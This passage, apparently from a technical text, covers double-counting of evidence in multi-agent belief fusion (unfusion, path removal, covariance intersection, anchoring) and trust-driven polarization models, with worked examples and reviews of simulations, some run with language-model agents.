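*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several ways two streams of data can overlap. They may share a source of noise, start from the same map, or already contain each other's measurements. A robot that fuses them as if they were independent becomes overconfident. The textbook recommends comparing the robot's observed errors with those its stated uncertainty predicts, and treating a lasting mismatch as a sign of an overlooked dependence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) describes independence of errors as an assumption that routinely fails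 when several agents pool their estimates.

### Sending or subtracting evidence

The most direct fix is for agents to send each piece of evidence only once. If Ann, Bob and Carol report only their own inspections, none of them will receive their own evidence back. But Carol doesn't hear from Ann directly, so she will never learn of Ann's inspection. If Bob forwards it to Carol, she will pass it on to Ann as new evidence. Each piece of evidence therefore needs a label, such as "Ann's inspection of 3 May", so that Ann can recognise it and discard it.

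Labels solve the problem exactly, but they make messages longer and require memory that keeps growing. They also require evidence in separate items, and an expert's overall judgement often doesn't come that way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests a version for sensors, in which robots exchange the differences between what they measured and what they expected. It claims only that these differences are closer to independent than full estimates are.

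Agents can also send whole opinions and subtract the part that the receiver already has. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, works out how to remove one known contribution from a fused opinion. If C is the cumulative fusion of A and B, then r_A = r_C − r_B, and in belief masses

b_A = (b_C·u_B − b_B·u_C) / (u_B − u_C + u_B·u_C)  and  u_A = u_B·u_C / (u_B − u_C + u_B·u_C).

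In his example, the fused opinion is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and B's is (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). With W = 2, the fused opinion holds 36 pieces of evidence for and 2 against, of which B contributed 7 and 1. Subtracting B's evidence leaves A with 29 for and 1 against, which gives the opinion (0.906, 0.031, 0.063). The paper prints a belief of 0.93, which makes the masses add up to more than one. *Fission of Opinions in Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2009) renames the subtraction "unfusion" and uses "fission" to mean splitting one opinion into two independent parts.

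Subtraction takes some care when agents discount each other. Suppose Ann and Bob have three favourable pieces of evidence each and trust each other at 0.5. After one exchange, Bob has 3.86 pieces, of which 0.86 came from Ann. If Ann subtracts the three pieces she sent, she also removes most of Bob's own evidence. Bob should do the subtracting, because he knows how much of her evidence he kept. Ann must also remove his previous report before she adds the next one, or his own three pieces will pile up in her total. If both do this, each stays at 3.86 pieces and a probability of 0.829. The agents who started at 0.6 and 0.9 would stay at 0.739 and 0.902, and because they only half trust each other, they have no reason to agree.

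Even between two agents, the method can't recover evidence that has cancelled. If Ann's three pieces of evidence for a claim have cancelled Bob's three against it, subtracting hers from the empty result leaves minus three pieces for it, which isn't a valid opinion. The method also fails for dogmatic opinions, because they represent infinite evidence and subtracting one infinite amount from another has no definite answer.

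In the triangle, subtracting each neighbour's own contribution isn't enough, because Carol received nothing directly from Ann and so has nothing to subtract when she reports to Ann. Removing the repetition requires knowing the whole route the information took. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) treats each agent at each moment as a separate node and uses the record of messages to work out which earlier estimates a node should add or subtract. In its example, the first node's estimate reaches the seventh by several routes, so the seventh adds the estimates of the fifth and sixth nodes and subtracts that of the first, which removes the repetition completely. If the direct link from the first node to the seventh is missing, the seventh doesn't have the estimate it needs to subtract, and exact removal is impossible.

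In the simulations in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), agents' estimates came very close to those of an ideal group without repetition, both on a star-shaped network and on others. Those results depend on knowing who told whom what and when, and agents under the update rule don't keep that record.

### Removing paths

Another approach is to cut links until no evidence can arrive twice. Jøsang and Bhuiyan describe a procedure for trust networks that removes paths one at a time, starting with the least certain, until each remaining link appears only once in the formula for the result.

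In their example, Alice wants to know whether David is reliable. She can ask Bob and Claire, who both know David, and Bob also knows Claire. Every link has belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. There are three paths to David: through Bob, through Claire, and through Bob and then Claire. Fusing all three as if they were independent gives Alice 22.4 pieces of evidence and an uncertainty of 0.082, but counts Claire's opinion of David twice. Dropping the longest path leaves 17.1 pieces and an uncertainty of 0.105. Keeping only the longest path leaves an uncertainty of 0.271.

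Splitting a link prevents evidence from being counted twice without deleting the link. Alice could divide the evidence behind Claire's opinion of David into two shares, use one on each path that needs it, and do the same with her own evidence about Bob. Jøsang and Bhuiyan tried every division in this example to find the one with the lowest uncertainty. The best division gave the longest path no evidence, which is the same as deleting that path. They concluded that simplification loses nothing relevant, but they tested only one set of values in one network and left the general case open.

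In the test network of Škorić and colleagues, the handling of repeated links can change the result a lot. With standard discounting, 0.65 of a piece of evidence reached the first user when the calculation repeated some links, and 0.32 when they removed a link to avoid the repetition. Jøsang expects the result to have too little uncertainty when paths overlap and too much when links are deleted.

In Ann's triangle, cutting the link from Carol to Ann stops the echo, but if Carol inspects the bridge herself next week, Ann won't hear about it. A simplified graph works for only one question from one asker, so Bob and Carol would each need a different one. It also stops repetition only within a single pass, since two agents who use a remaining link every day still repeat themselves.

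### Solving for the whole network at once

Škorić and colleagues wanted to keep every link, including those in loops. Their method keeps the original evidence separate from the weights agents put on it and recalculates only the weights.

Let A_ij be agent i's opinion of agent j from direct experience, and X_ij the opinion it should hold after taking everyone's experience into account. With evidence-based discounting, which multiplies evidence by a factor g that depends on trust,

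X_ij = A_ij ⊕ [g(X_ik)·A_kj] ⊕ …

with one bracket for each other agent k. The unknown X appears on both sides, so the algorithm starts from a guess, calculates the right-hand side, puts the result back in and repeats until the opinions stop changing. Agent i then fuses its direct opinion about the bridge with everyone else's direct opinions, each multiplied by g(X_ij).

Every repetition starts again from the original opinions A, so however long the algorithm runs, it multiplies each original piece of evidence by at most one. An agent's evidence about j can therefore never exceed the total evidence about j. Suppose Ann has 8 favourable pieces of evidence about Bob, Bob has 8 about Carol, and Carol has 8 about Bob. If g is the belief part of trust, Ann's evidence about Bob settles at 14.2 pieces, her own 8 plus 6.2 of Carol's, and would reach 16 only if she trusted Carol completely.

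In the bridge triangle, Bob and Carol have no direct evidence, so Ann keeps exactly one piece. This works because agents publish their own observations. Škorić and colleagues note that a different equation applies if opinions travel only along the links, as they do under the update rule. Each agent would then fuse its direct evidence with its neighbours' current opinions, and Ann's observation would still return to her, multiplied by g at each of the three steps. Her total would be 1/(1 − g³) pieces, which is 1.14 at g = 0.5 and 3.7 at g = 0.9. If all three listened to each other in both directions, her total would grow without limit even at g = 0.5.

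The researchers tried the algorithm on data from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 nodes and 44,796 interactions. They grouped the nodes into 200 clusters and counted uploaded data as evidence for a user and downloaded data as evidence against. The calculation converged after 47 rounds when g was the belief part of trust, 24 when it was the square root of that belief, and 9 with the threshold version. With standard discounting, it still hadn't met the stopping rule after 1,000 rounds, but its total change per round had fallen to about 10⁻⁸, against a target of 10⁻¹⁰, so for most purposes it had settled too.

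They prefer evidence-based discounting partly because it spread more evidence through the network. Wider spread doesn't show that the resulting beliefs are accurate, and each byte of a transfer is hardly an independent observation of someone's character. They prove that evidence can't grow without bound, but not that the solution is unique when the network has loops. They also leave attacks for later work, though the method seems vulnerable to them because Bob's praise of an accomplice increases the weight of the accomplice's praise of Bob.

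### Fusion for unknown overlap

The repairs so far need to know where evidence came from. Covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Julier and Uhlmann, doesn't. It combines estimates of a quantity, such as a robot's position, when nobody knows how far their errors are related. Each estimate comes with a covariance matrix Σ, which extends the variance to several dimensions, and its inverse measures precision. Independent estimates would have their precisions added. In the form given in *State Estimation* (2026), covariance intersection takes a weighted mean instead:

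Σ⁻¹ = w·Σ_A⁻¹ + (1 − w)·Σ_B⁻¹, with w between 0 and 1.

Suppose one robot knows a position with variance 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, while another knows it with variance 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south. Adding the precisions gives a variance of 0.8 in each direction, while covariance intersection with w = 0.5 gives 1.6. The true variance of the covariance intersection estimate is 0.8 if the robots' errors are independent and 1.44 if they are perfectly correlated, so 1.6 does not understate it in either case. Covariance intersection never understates the variance, whatever the value of w, provided that neither robot understates its own error.

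Covariance intersection is pessimistic. *State Estimation* points out that it treats all the data as fully correlated and so can't exploit any independent information. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* proposes a less cautious method, which did better than covariance intersection in simulations of agents measuring each other's relative positions.

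Evidence counts can replace precision, which gives r = w·r_A + (1 − w)·r_B. The result never contains more evidence than the better-informed agent had, so it can't exceed the evidence the two agents actually have between them. If Carol reports Ann's single observation back to her, Ann still has one piece of evidence.

The choice of w matters more here than in the robot example. Each robot can contribute the dimension of the position it knows best, but an opinion has only a single total of evidence. Choosing w for the lowest uncertainty therefore means keeping whichever opinion has more evidence. This gives the right result when Bob has read two of the eight reports Ann has read, a case that averaging and weighted fusion both got wrong. It also prevents erosion under partial trust, because Ann never replaces her opinion with a weaker copy. But if Ann and Bob have each read eight different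 reports, each will stay at eight reports' worth of evidence forever, and an agent can never learn from someone who knows less.

### Averaging evidence counts

Agents who want to learn from everyone can fix the weights in advance and average their evidence counts as DeGroot's agents average probabilities:

r_i(t+1) = Σ_j m_ij·r_j(t), where each agent's weights sum to one.

Agents now use trust to set the weight m_ij instead of discounting opinions. Identical opinions therefore stay the same at any level of trust, and giving a neighbour no weight doesn't erode an agent's own belief.

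Suppose Ann has half a piece of favourable evidence and Bob has eight, and they use the weights from the DeGroot example, where Ann gave Bob 0.3 and Bob gave Ann 0.2. After one round they have 2.75 and 6.5 pieces. The gap halves every round. The long-run weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so both settle at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 5 pieces, a probability of 0.857. This is higher than the 0.78 they reached by averaging probabilities with the same weights, because Bob's opinion rests on more evidence.

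As with averaging fusion, an agent's new probability is a weighted mean of the old ones, so it lies between them. If two agents give each other equal weight, the sum of their uncertainties can't rise. The rule therefore has the three properties that Alvim and colleagues wanted, without requiring full trust.

Its weakness is that it never adds evidence together. If Ann's half piece of evidence is new to Bob, they have 8.5 pieces between them, and if Bob already had it, they have 8. Five is too low in both cases. In the triangle with equal weights, Ann's observation would end up as a third of a piece for each agent.

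When the evidence is independent, the agents can correct this by dividing their starting counts by their long-run weights. Ann would start with 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and Bob with 8/0.6 = 13.33. The average would then settle at 8.5 pieces and a probability of 0.905, which is what their evidence supports. In the triangle, each agent would multiply its starting count by three, and all of them would end with one piece. But the agents must know their influence in the whole network, and the correction doesn't reveal whether two of them started from the same report.

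### Forgetting and anchoring

Agents can also limit repetition by letting old evidence fade. Suppose two agents with identical opinions use cumulative fusion, trust each other at p, and multiply their own evidence by a memory factor γ before each update:

R(t+1) = γ·R(t) + p·W·R(t) / (W + (1 − p)·R(t)).

At rest, the evidence gained equals the evidence forgotten. Dividing by R gives 1 − γ = p·W / (W + (1 − p)·R), so

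R = W·(p/(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − p),

as long as p is greater than 1 − γ. Otherwise the agents forget faster than they can remind each other, and their evidence falls to zero. With p = 0.5, W = 2 and γ = 0.7, they settle at 2.67 pieces. If all of it is favourable, their probability is 0.786.

Repetition no longer leads to certainty, but the agents' initial evidence no longer affects their final belief. Two agents who began with a thousand favourable inspections and two who began with a faint rumour both end at 0.786, because their continued exchange sustains the belief.

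An anchor brings the initial evidence back. The agent never forgets its own starting evidence R₀, and only what it has heard since then fades:

R(t+1) = R₀ + γ·(R(t) − R₀) + p·W·R(t) / (W + (1 − p)·R(t)).

The table compares the two rules for p = 0.5, γ = 0.7 and favourable evidence only.

| Starting evidence of each agent | At rest without an anchor | At rest with an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 (0.786) | 3.71 (0.825) |
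| 3 | 2.67 (0.786) | 7.31 (0.893) |
| 30 | 2.67 (0.786) | 36.0 (0.974) |

The result now depends on what the agents knew, but it still counts some evidence more than once. If two agents each start with three independent pieces of evidence, they have six between them, yet each ends with 7.31. One neighbour can add at most p·W/((1 − p)(1 − γ)) pieces to an agent's total, or 6.67 here. An addition of that size matters little to an agent with 30 pieces of its own, but a great deal to one with half a piece.

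Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built a rule of this kind into simulated discussions between language models. The program stores each agent's belief as a number outside the model. One call to the model turns that belief into a short comment, and another reads the comment and returns a value e between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports one of two answers. Every listener then updates two running totals, α for that answer and β for the other:

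α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e  and  β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + 1 − e.

The belief is α/(α + β). The starting total κ = α₀ + β₀ sets how stubborn the agent is. Each comment counts as one unit, whatever evidence the speaker has, and there is no discounting for trust. Faded comments can add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) units, so the starting belief keeps a permanent weight of

κ(1 − γ) / (κ(1 − γ) + 1).

With γ = 0.7, the weight on the starting belief is 0.83 for a stubborn agent (κ = 16) and 0.23 for a pliable one (κ = 1). An agent whose belief has settled therefore mixes its starting belief with what it hears, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

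Twenty agents, who all heard each other, discussed for 20 rounds whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. The researchers ran this five times with each of four language models. When stubborn agents held the two extremes and pliable ones started in between, disagreement lasted. The final beliefs matched the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also tested γ = 1 on one of the models, and the same population came close to consensus. The variance of its beliefs fell from 0.053 to about 0.0001, and R² dropped to −1.1, a worse fit than predicting the average belief for every agent.

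Akbar and colleagues call the version with γ = 1 "exact Bayes" and prove that it always leads to consensus. But it is exact only if every comment brings new evidence, and here each agent hears the same 19 people in every round. By the end, each agent has counted 380 comments, which reduce the weight of even a stubborn agent's starting belief to 4%, so the consensus again comes from double counting. Forgetting limits this double counting only crudely. At γ = 0.7, a comment keeps only about a thousandth of its weight after 19 more comments, so an agent mostly remembers the last few speakers.

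A formula updates the beliefs, so the close match with theory mainly shows that the models' comments conveyed those beliefs accurately enough, though not perfectly. In a population with almost no anchor (κ = 0.1) and an average starting belief of 0.5, the agents agreed on 0.50 with one OpenAI model and 0.44 with another, but on 0.15 with a Claude model and 0.01 with a Llama model. The Claude and Llama models' comments distorted beliefs mostly in one direction, and these small errors accumulated as agents passed beliefs on. Anchored populations stayed near the predicted values with all four models, because every update pulled agents back towards their starting beliefs.

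The same pull works against good evidence. An agent with κ = 16 that starts at 0.1 and then hears only full support for the other answer settles at 0.26.

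## Letting trust change as agents agree or disagree

So far Ann's trust in Bob has stayed fixed while they talk. In practice people revise their trust, and when they can't check a source's answers, they often judge it by whether it agrees with them. If Bob agrees with Ann, she trusts him more and learns more from him, which brings their beliefs even closer. She trusts Carol less if Carol disagrees, and learns less from her, so their disagreement is more likely to last. Under fixed trust, a network stays divided only if some agents ignore others or refuse to change their beliefs. When trust changes, a group can become divided even if everyone in it could influence everyone else at first.

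### Trust that depends on distance

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied the simplest version, in which trust is all or nothing, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002). Each agent averages its belief with those within a fixed distance of it and ignores the rest. The table shows six agents with a distance limit of 0.25.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
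|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.733 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

At the start, agents 3 and 4 listen to each other, which links the two halves of the group. But they also listen to the agents on their own side, which pulls the two of them apart. After two rounds the gap between them is 0.267, just over the limit, and from then on neither half listens to the other. If every agent had kept listening to the same agents as in the first round, all six would have settled at 0.5. If the limit is raised to 0.35, all six agree on 0.5 by the third round.

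Bounded confidence compares agents' probabilities without considering the evidence behind them. If Ann knows nothing about the bridge, her probability is 0.5, so with a limit of 0.25 she would ignore Bob's 0.9, although she has no reason to reject what he says. *Consensus in the Presence of Multiple Opinion Leaders* (2016) instead uses Shafer's belief functions, which can express ignorance, and lets agents learn only from neighbours whose evidence is similar to theirs. Followers can adopt the consensus of a single group of leaders, but with several opinion leaders the agents generally end up in separate clusters, even though they can express uncertainty.

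### Weights that shrink but never reach zero

Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, replace the sharp limit with a gradual one. Their agents hold single probabilities, as in DeGroot's model. The influence of agent j on agent i is a fixed weight I_ji, multiplied by a confirmation-bias factor of one minus the distance between their beliefs:

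x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + (1/n_i)·Σ_j I_ji·(1 − |x_j(t) − x_i(t)|)·(x_j(t) − x_i(t)),

where n_i is the number of agents i listens to, including itself. A neighbour 0.9 away therefore pulls no harder than one 0.1 away, and the pull is strongest at a distance of one half.

This bias delays agreement but does not split the group. If two agents give each other full weight, the formula squares the gap between them in every round, so the gap shrinks towards zero unless it is exactly 1. A gap of 0.8 becomes 0.64, then 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03. A gap of 0.99 takes eight rounds to fall below 0.1.

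The paper proves more generally that if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, all beliefs converge to one value unless everyone starts at exactly 0 or 1. As in DeGroot's model, the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs can't grow. If that gap starts below 1, no bias factor ever falls below the smallest starting value, so the weights stay large enough for the gap to close. When everyone has the same number of neighbours and influence is mutual, the agents settle on the average of their starting beliefs.

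Polarization can still rise before agents converge. Alvim and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in two groups, with a weight of 0.5 inside each group and 0.1 between groups. Agents soon agreed within each group, which increased polarization, and the two groups converged only later.

They also find that polarization can last forever only if some agent influences others more or less than they influence it, part of the network is cut off, everyone starts at 0 or 1, or agents approach 0.5 from opposite sides. The last case arises because polarization is measured by sorting beliefs into bins, and such agents can stay in different bins forever. The authors defend this measure by pointing out that two people with nearly equal beliefs may still decide differently about a vaccine.

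Distance can divide a group in one model but not the other because weights reach zero only in the first. Real trust could be of either type, since people may discount an opponent's views or stop reading them altogether.

### Discounting by similarity

In subjective logic, a modeller can use similarity directly as the trust p in the discounting step. Zhang, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Winning the Social Media Influence Battle*, calculate it as the cosine of the angle between two agents' belief and disbelief:

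p = (b_A·b_B + d_A·d_B) / (√(b_A² + d_A²)·√(b_B² + d_B²)).

The cosine depends only on the ratio of belief to disbelief. If Ann has b = 0.1 and u = 0.9 while Bob has b = 0.8 and u = 0.2, their similarity is 1, so she trusts him completely because they lean the same way on one question, even though she has little evidence about it. If she has no evidence at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on an email network of 1,133 people, where one party spread true information and another spread false information. Each party picked 50 people as seeds, one at a time. The false party moved first in every round, but the true party's seeds sent their message twice. Ordinary users started with almost no evidence, and what they had was split evenly between the two sides.

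Under their formulas, the first message matters a great deal. A new user's similarity to either party is about 0.71. After a single false report, the user's similarity to the true party falls to about 0.02, so the correction has almost no effect.

The researchers tried four methods of choosing seeds for the true party against six strategies of the false party. Averaged over all 24 combinations, about 259 people ended on the true side under similarity-based trust, which was no better than the roughly 268 when users trusted everyone fully. Under a third rule, which set trust to (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B), the average was 863.

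Zhang and colleagues credit this to agents remaining open to new evidence. But part of the gain may come from a step that only the third rule included, which restored uncertainty to users with strong but conflicting evidence. Under all three rules, users stopped updating once their uncertainty fell low enough. An experiment that added the restoring step to every rule would show how much of the gain came from the choice of trust.

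### Inferring reliability from agreement

Trusting people who agree with you looks like a bias, but some of it follows from probability theory. Let C be Ann's probability that the bridge is safe, and ρ the chance that Bob reports the truth, whatever the truth is. If the bridge is safe, he says "safe" with probability ρ. If it isn't, he says "safe" with probability 1 − ρ. The chance that Ann hears "safe" is therefore

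ρC + (1 − ρ)(1 − C) = (1 − C) + ρ(2C − 1).

When C is above 0.5, this chance increases with ρ, so reliable sources are more likely than unreliable ones to tell Ann what she already believes. By Bayes' theorem, hearing "safe" should raise her estimate of ρ and hearing "unsafe" should lower it. When C is 0.5, his report gives her no evidence about his reliability.

Ann doesn't know ρ, so she spreads her probability over its possible values. Let p be the mean of that spread, which is her trust, and v its variance. Her overall chance of hearing "safe" is D = pC + (1 − p)(1 − C). If she does hear it, then

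C becomes pC/D  and  p becomes p + (2C − 1)·v/D.

If she hears "unsafe",

C becomes (1 − p)C/(1 − D)  and  p becomes p − (2C − 1)·v/(1 − D).

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, give the same rules for the full distribution of ρ. Their formula for belief after a contrary report repeats 1 − p in the denominator where p should be, so as printed, a contrary report would leave belief unchanged.

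Suppose Ann assigns safety a probability of 0.8. Bob's record of 8 right and 2 wrong gives p = 0.75 and v = 0.0144. The table compares him with a source that has no record and one that was right 2 times and wrong 8 times.

| Source's record | Report | Probability of safety after the report | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | "Safe" | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.763 |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | "Unsafe" | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
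| None | "Safe" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| None | "Unsafe" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 right, 8 wrong | "Safe" | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 2 right, 8 wrong | "Unsafe" | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.237 |

Ann's trust in Bob falls about twice as much when he disagrees as it rises when he agrees, because she expected him to agree. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.65 for agreement and 0.35 for disagreement, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, so she can't expect in advance to trust him more. The stranger's report changes only her trust in the stranger, not her belief about the bridge. A report of "unsafe" from the source that is usually wrong makes her more confident that the bridge is safe, as it does under the opposite-belief operator.

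The inference is sound only if Ann based her 0.8 on her own evidence. If she got it from Bob last week, his repeating it now is no evidence of how reliable he is. Agents following the update rule keep no record that would let them tell these cases apart.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) cites experiments by Collins and colleagues (2018) in which participants rated a source as less reliable after it made an unexpected claim.

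### Simulated groups of Bayesian agents

Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson at Lund University built these rules into a simulation program called Laputa. Its agents consider a single claim. Each can consult its own outside source, which Angere and Olsson call inquiry, or hear from other agents. An agent speaks only when its belief is strong enough, and says only that the claim is true or false. After every message, the listener updates both its belief in the claim and its trust in the speaker.

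Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian simulation model of group deliberation and polarization*, found that agents who start out leaning the same way become more extreme and trust one another more. In one experiment, he ran 1,000 networks for ten rounds without any inquiry. Starting beliefs averaged just over 0.5 and trust averaged 0.75. By the end, nearly every agent was certain that the claim was true, although no new evidence had entered the group. Groups split when agents trusted others who gave false reports or distrusted others who told the truth.

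Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel then looked for conditions that would prevent a split. They combined five patterns of starting belief with three patterns of trust, and then varied trust more finely, for 285 kinds of group in all. Each group had 50 agents, whose inquiries were right about 60% of the time on average. All the groups polarized to some degree, and most reached the maximum, with half the agents certain the claim was true and half certain it was false.

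They also tested several explanations. Making agents get new information from inquiry before speaking again didn't help, so repetition wasn't the cause. Network density wasn't the cause either. When they switched off trust updating, the groups still polarized, but more slowly. They collected those last results by hand from fewer runs, which makes the results less certain than the main ones.

If trust updating isn't needed, the feedback described at the start of this section can't be the whole explanation. Olsson points to agents whose trust in a source is below one half. They treat its reports as evidence for the opposite, so a single message can push two listeners' beliefs apart. Trust updating speeds this up by lowering trust below one half in more relationships. An agent using the belief-only operator would stop listening to an opponent, but the opponent couldn't push its beliefs further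 away.

### Whether such polarization is rational

Olsson argues that polarization can be rational. In his example, John gives a claim a probability of 0.25 and Mary gives it 0.75. Both repeatedly hear from the same source that the claim is true, and both start with a trust of 0.5 in that source, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first report doesn't change their beliefs, but it lowers John's trust to 0.49 and raises Mary's to 0.51. From the second report on, their beliefs move further apart, and after 20 rounds John is almost certain that the claim is false and Mary is almost certain that it is true.

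But this example depends on a shortcut in Laputa. Before each report, the program treats the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source as independent. After a report in favour of the claim, they are related, because the source was right if the claim is true and wrong if it is false. Exact Bayesian updating would take this into account and leave John and Mary at 0.25 and 0.75, however many such reports they received. Each considers a reliability of ρ exactly as likely as 1 − ρ, so any number of reports in favour of the claim is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

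Olsson's variant of the example doesn't have this weakness. If John's trust starts at 0.46 and Mary's at 0.54, one report moves them to 0.22 and 0.78, and exact updating would also move them further apart. According to *Polarization and disagreement*, people who agree about a claim beforehand can diverge just because they differ in how reliable they think their sources are. For example, two people who both start at 0.5, with trust of 0.7 and 0.3, move to 0.7 and 0.3 after a single report. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that ideally rational agents can polarize even when they share an endless and growing stream of evidence.

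Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel draw the opposite lesson from their simulations. They think Laputa's agents aren't fully rational because the agents don't respond to higher-order evidence, that is, evidence about how well they themselves reason. On this view, when an equally careful colleague disagrees with you, you should lower your trust in your own inquiries as well as in the colleague. Olsson replies that groups polarize even when nobody inquires, so lowering trust in one's own inquiries can't prevent it. His reply addresses this particular remedy, which Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel neither spelled out as a formula nor simulated, but not the broader worry that an agent surrounded by dissenters should doubt its own judgement.

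A different objection is that people can predict how their beliefs will shift, whereas a Bayesian can't expect her belief to move in a particular direction. If Ann expects her degree of belief to be 0.9 tomorrow, it should be 0.9 today. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* (2022) argues that people can predict their own polarization when they are about to hear mixed evidence or talk to like-minded friends. If so, models such as Laputa may show how Bayesian agents could polarize without explaining why people do. The objection leaves open whether people who polarize predictably are irrational or follow some other reasonable rule.

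Olsson also defends polarization by its results, measuring a group's success by its average belief in the true answer. If John starts at 0.1 and Mary at 0.75, and the claim is true, their average rises from 0.425 to 0.5 as they polarize to 0 and 1. But this measure rewards exaggeration, like the linear scoring rule discussed earlier. Their mean squared error rises from 0.44 to 0.5, because John is now certain the claim is false.

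Laputa therefore supports the limited conclusion that differences in trust can divide agents who reason perfectly well, so division alone doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly. The near-universal polarization in the simulations is weaker evidence about ideal reasoners, because the simulated agents forget how their beliefs and trust are connected and treat sources who have talked to each other as independent.

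### Lowering trust when sources conflict

Ann can also learn about her sources by comparing their opinions with each other instead of with her own, as Jøsang and colleagues propose in their 2015 paper on trust revision. In their example, a local tells Alice that a restaurant is popular with locals, and a fellow traveller then says he ate there, saw no locals and found it bad. At least one of them is probably unreliable, so Alice should trust both less before combining their opinions.

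The size of the reduction depends on the degree of conflict between the two discounted opinions. With two possible answers, that is

DC = |P_B − P_C|·(1 − u_B)(1 − u_C),

so a disagreement between two very uncertain opinions counts for little. The more uncertain opinion takes the larger share of the blame. The shares are u_B/(u_B + u_C) for B and u_C/(u_B + u_C) for C. Each source loses belief and uncertainty in proportion, and the loss becomes distrust. The projected trust in B is therefore multiplied by one minus B's share of DC.

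Suppose Ann trusts Bob at 0.75 and Carol, a stranger, at 0.5. Bob reports belief of 0.8 and uncertainty of 0.2, while Carol reports disbelief of 0.8 and uncertainty of 0.2. After discounting, Bob's report has a probability of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.4, and Carol's has a probability of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.6. The degree of conflict is the difference between the probabilities multiplied by one minus each uncertainty, or 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. The conflict is divided in proportion to uncertainty, with 40% assigned to Bob and 60% to Carol. Ann's trust in Bob therefore falls to 0.714 and her trust in Carol to 0.464.

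This rule ignores Ann's own view, so it doesn't directly reward sources for agreeing with her. But it can't raise trust, so an honest source loses some whenever it contradicts a dishonest one. If the same two reports were compared in every round, both sources would keep losing trust over a single disagreement.

Jøsang and colleagues simulated advisers who told the truth 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and measured the correlation between the reduction in trust in an adviser and the error in its advice. The correlation was 0.33 for randomly chosen pairs, 0.77 when a bad adviser was compared with a good one, and −0.05 when a good adviser was compared with a bad one. The method is therefore most useful when most sources are good. Jøsang and colleagues also warn that honest sources can conflict if they saw small samples or observed the situation at different times, in which case trust in them should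 not be reduced.

### Opinions and distrust updated together

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, study the most complete version of this feedback. Their agents discuss several yes-or-no issues, so two agents can agree on some and disagree on others. Each issue is a vector x, each agent has a vector of weights w, and the agent answers yes if w · x is positive. Each agent also estimates how much it distrusts every other agent, and tracks how uncertain each of its estimates is.

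When an agent hears an answer, it uses two probabilities: C, its own estimate that the answer is correct, and q, its estimate that the speaker is misleading. The chance of hearing the answer is then C + q − 2Cq, which equals Ann's D once q is replaced by 1 − p. The agent adjusts both its weights and its distrust in the direction that would have made the answer less surprising. If a trusted speaker disagrees with the agent, the less certain of the two estimates changes more. For example, an agent that is sure of its opinion but unsure whether to trust the speaker mostly loses trust. An agent that distrusts the speaker moves away from the answer.

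The researchers tested both halves of the rule on a language model, gpt-5.6-luna. To test opinions, they gave the model six records from invented archives and asked which of two fictional things the records favoured. They also told it how many of 20 earlier questions an analyst had answered correctly, and what the analyst now said. They then added contrary records until the model changed its answer, and measured the effect of the analyst's statement as the difference between the number of records needed with and without it. Over 550 measurements, the model moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of cases, and the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction.

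In the test of trust, the model received an opinion on a mild topic, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of education, and some earlier statements by another agent. It estimated the chance that the agent's judgement was sound, before and after a new statement that strongly agreed or disagreed with the opinion. Of 712 changes in this estimate, 86.0% were in the predicted direction, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.85.

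Both tests used one model at a low reasoning setting, and the researchers fitted the overall size of the changes separately in each. The trust test gave the model little evidence about a source's judgement except agreement, because the topics have no settled answers and the prompts never mentioned a track record. The test therefore shows that the model treats agreement as a sign of good judgement when it has no better evidence, but not that it would give agreement more weight than a track record.

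Caticha and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents, using the formulas instead of a language model. They gave each agent one of two labels unrelated to the issues. A "biased" agent perceived messages from agents with its own label as agreeing with it more than they did, by an amount b, and messages from agents with the other label as agreeing less by the same amount. A negative b reversed this. The outcome depended on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it.

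| Bias | Whom agents trust | What happens to opinions |
|---|---|---|
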